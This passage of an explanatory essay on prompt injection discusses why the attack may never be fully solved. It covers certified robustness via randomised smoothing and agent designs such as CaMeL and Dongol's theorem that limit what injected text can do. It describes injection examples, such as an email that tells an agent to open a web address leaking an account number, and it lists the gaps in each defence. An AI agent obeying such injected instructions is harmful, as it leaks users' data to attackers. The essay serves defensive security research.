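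Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that some cryptographic weaknesses that seemed artificial later proved practical. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network in 2016. The theorem shows only that no fast external filter can protect every possible model. Their broader conclusion, that external filters cannot make AI safe, would require evidence that the models people use can hide instructions in this way.

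### Why prompt injection may never disappear

Two official statements from December 2025 are about AI systems already in use. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated". Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people.

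SQL injection is an older attack than prompt injection, in which someone types database commands into an input such as a website form. Developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and treat whatever the user types as data. Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, argues that protection against prompt injection that works 99% of the time is not enough, because parameterised queries work every time when developers use them correctly (Willison, 2025).

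David C explains that a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. Training can make the model less likely to follow instructions in an email but does not create that boundary. He therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the harm a confused model can do.

These are informed judgements about current language models. They do not rule out a future model that can separate instructions from data, and they leave open whether a larger system can be secure when one of its parts is not.

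### Guarantees against small changes

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter a classifier's answer for a given input, so it covers all attacks within that limit, including ones nobody has invented yet.

Randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain such a guarantee. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original image can shift the vote only slightly, so a large majority is safe. *Position* (2025), whose full title adds that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the size of change that the guarantee covers:

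*r* = (*σ* / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

- *r* is the largest change covered, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the image's values.
- *σ* is the amount of noise.
- *p*₁ is a cautious estimate of the leading answer's share of the vote, and *p*₂ of the runner-up's.
- Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

If *σ* is 0.5 and the shares are 90% and 10%, *r* is 0.64. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. With each value scaled from 0 to 1, an *r* of 0.64 covers a change of about 3 brightness levels out of 255 in every value, while the usual attack test allows changes of up to 8 levels.

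Guarantees become harder to obtain as the permitted change grows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for an earlier method that measures an attack by the total change to all colour values. The method correctly classified and certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images against a total change of 0.5, but only 29.2% against a total change of 3. An attacker could reach a total of 3 by changing three colour values from minimum to maximum.

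Smoothing also has a small risk of certifying an image wrongly. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts this risk below 0.1% in typical use, but notes that the system must classify each image thousands of times or more. The paper describes an alternative that provides a guarantee without random sampling and is now used in models with billions of adjustable values. It limits how much a network's scores can change as the image changes. If no score can change by more than 1 per unit of change to the image, and the leading answer is ahead by 0.6, then no change smaller than 0.3 can reverse the result.

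*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that smoothing was designed for classification, where the system chooses from a fixed set of answers. Researchers have extended it to cover some geometric changes to images, but prompt injection is much harder. The attacker can write a new email, so a guarantee about small changes to an old one gives little protection.

### Designs that limit what an attack can do

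A system can also be secure if deceiving the model gains the attacker nothing. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted material, it should be restricted so that the material cannot trigger any harmful action. This is more like nesting in a hole that a cuckoo cannot enter than learning to recognise a cuckoo's egg.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is an early design of this kind. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

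1. One language model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. It never sees untrusted material.
2. Another model reads the untrusted material and extracts information from it, such as Bob's email address. This model cannot use any tools.
3. Ordinary software carries out the plan and labels every piece of information with its source and who may read it.
4. Before each action, fixed rules check these labels and allow or block the action.

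A malicious message can make the second model extract the wrong address for Bob, but it cannot add a step to the plan. The software also records that the address came from an untrusted source, so a rule can stop the agent from sending anything private to that address.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test while under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected system, and that no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. It needed nearly three times as much text processing. They also list what it leaves uncovered:

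- A malicious document can still make the agent write a misleading summary.
- Information can leak indirectly, for instance through whether the program stops with an error.
- The design trusts the user's request, even if someone has tricked the user into pasting in malicious text.
- Some tasks require untrusted material to decide what happens, such as adding a meeting to a calendar if an email asks for one. The system may then ask the user to approve the action, and people who see many such requests may stop reading them.

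Most tests of these designs have used fixed sets of attacks, a method that made earlier defences look much stronger than they were. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a related system, and the attack did no better than a standard one. But they used one handwritten attack and a small language model, and they work for a company that develops security tools for agents. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

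Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the whole plan before it starts. For example, they can require that an agent never disconnects a computer from a network without approval. Their method simplifies loops in the plan, so it may still reject some safe plans, even though the system no longer tries to recognise malicious text.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives a mathematical guarantee for some agents and checks it with proof software. In one example, an agent looks up a user's account number and then summarises an email. The email tells the agent to open a web address that contains the account number, which would reveal the number to the attacker. The task does not require opening web pages, so the system can safely remove that ability before the agent reads the email.

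Dongol's theorem covers systems that remove every tool an injection could use no later than the first time the agent reads untrusted material, and never restore them. An injection then cannot let an attacker distinguish between two secrets unless some ordinary message would also have done so. The guarantee holds however the model interprets the text, under these assumptions:

- Trusted software fixes the plan in advance and checks every action.
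- Each injection causes only one action, and when the model obeys it does not depend on the secrets.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their exact timing.

The theorem covers leaks of information but not harmful actions that reveal nothing, and it excludes agents that choose each step as they go. The protection can also make an agent less useful. For example, an agent that can't send messages once it has read an email cannot reply to it. Dongol notes that a system that blocked every action would count as secure by this definition, so developers must check separately that it can still do its job.

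These designs are the best evidence that prompt injection is partly solvable, because they can protect a system even when its language model is still easy to deceive. They suit agents with limited, predictable tasks. According to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both they and their defences rely on current language models.

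### What evolution's failures imply

Hosts' incomplete defences do not show that complete ones are impossible. Natural selection favours birds that leave more young, whether or not they are hard to deceive. A reed warbler may leave more young by accepting mimetic eggs when cuckoos are scarce, so a low rejection rate may reflect how much defence is worthwhile for the bird rather than how much is possible.

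Natural selection also cannot assemble a defence whose parts bring no benefit on their own. Engineers can build several parts of a defence before any of them is useful, and they can accept a large loss of convenience to protect something important. Even so, some hosts, such as great-tailed grackles, have evolved a nearly complete defence against foreign eggs.

Developers do not aim only for robustness either. A company that wants its product to be useful may stop improving a defence when further protection would annoy too many customers. Its systems would then remain exploitable for much the same reason that reed warblers do, which is that a stricter defence would have harmful side effects.

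Enquist and colleagues' argument applies better to artificial systems because it does not depend on what evolution favours. It requires a defender that cannot prepare separately for every signal and an opponent that benefits from finding new ones. Both conditions hold for a language model that reads untrusted text, so developers should expect attackers to keep finding weaknesses in it. But the argument also assumes that a successful deception benefits the attacker, and developers can reduce that benefit by restricting what the model can do.
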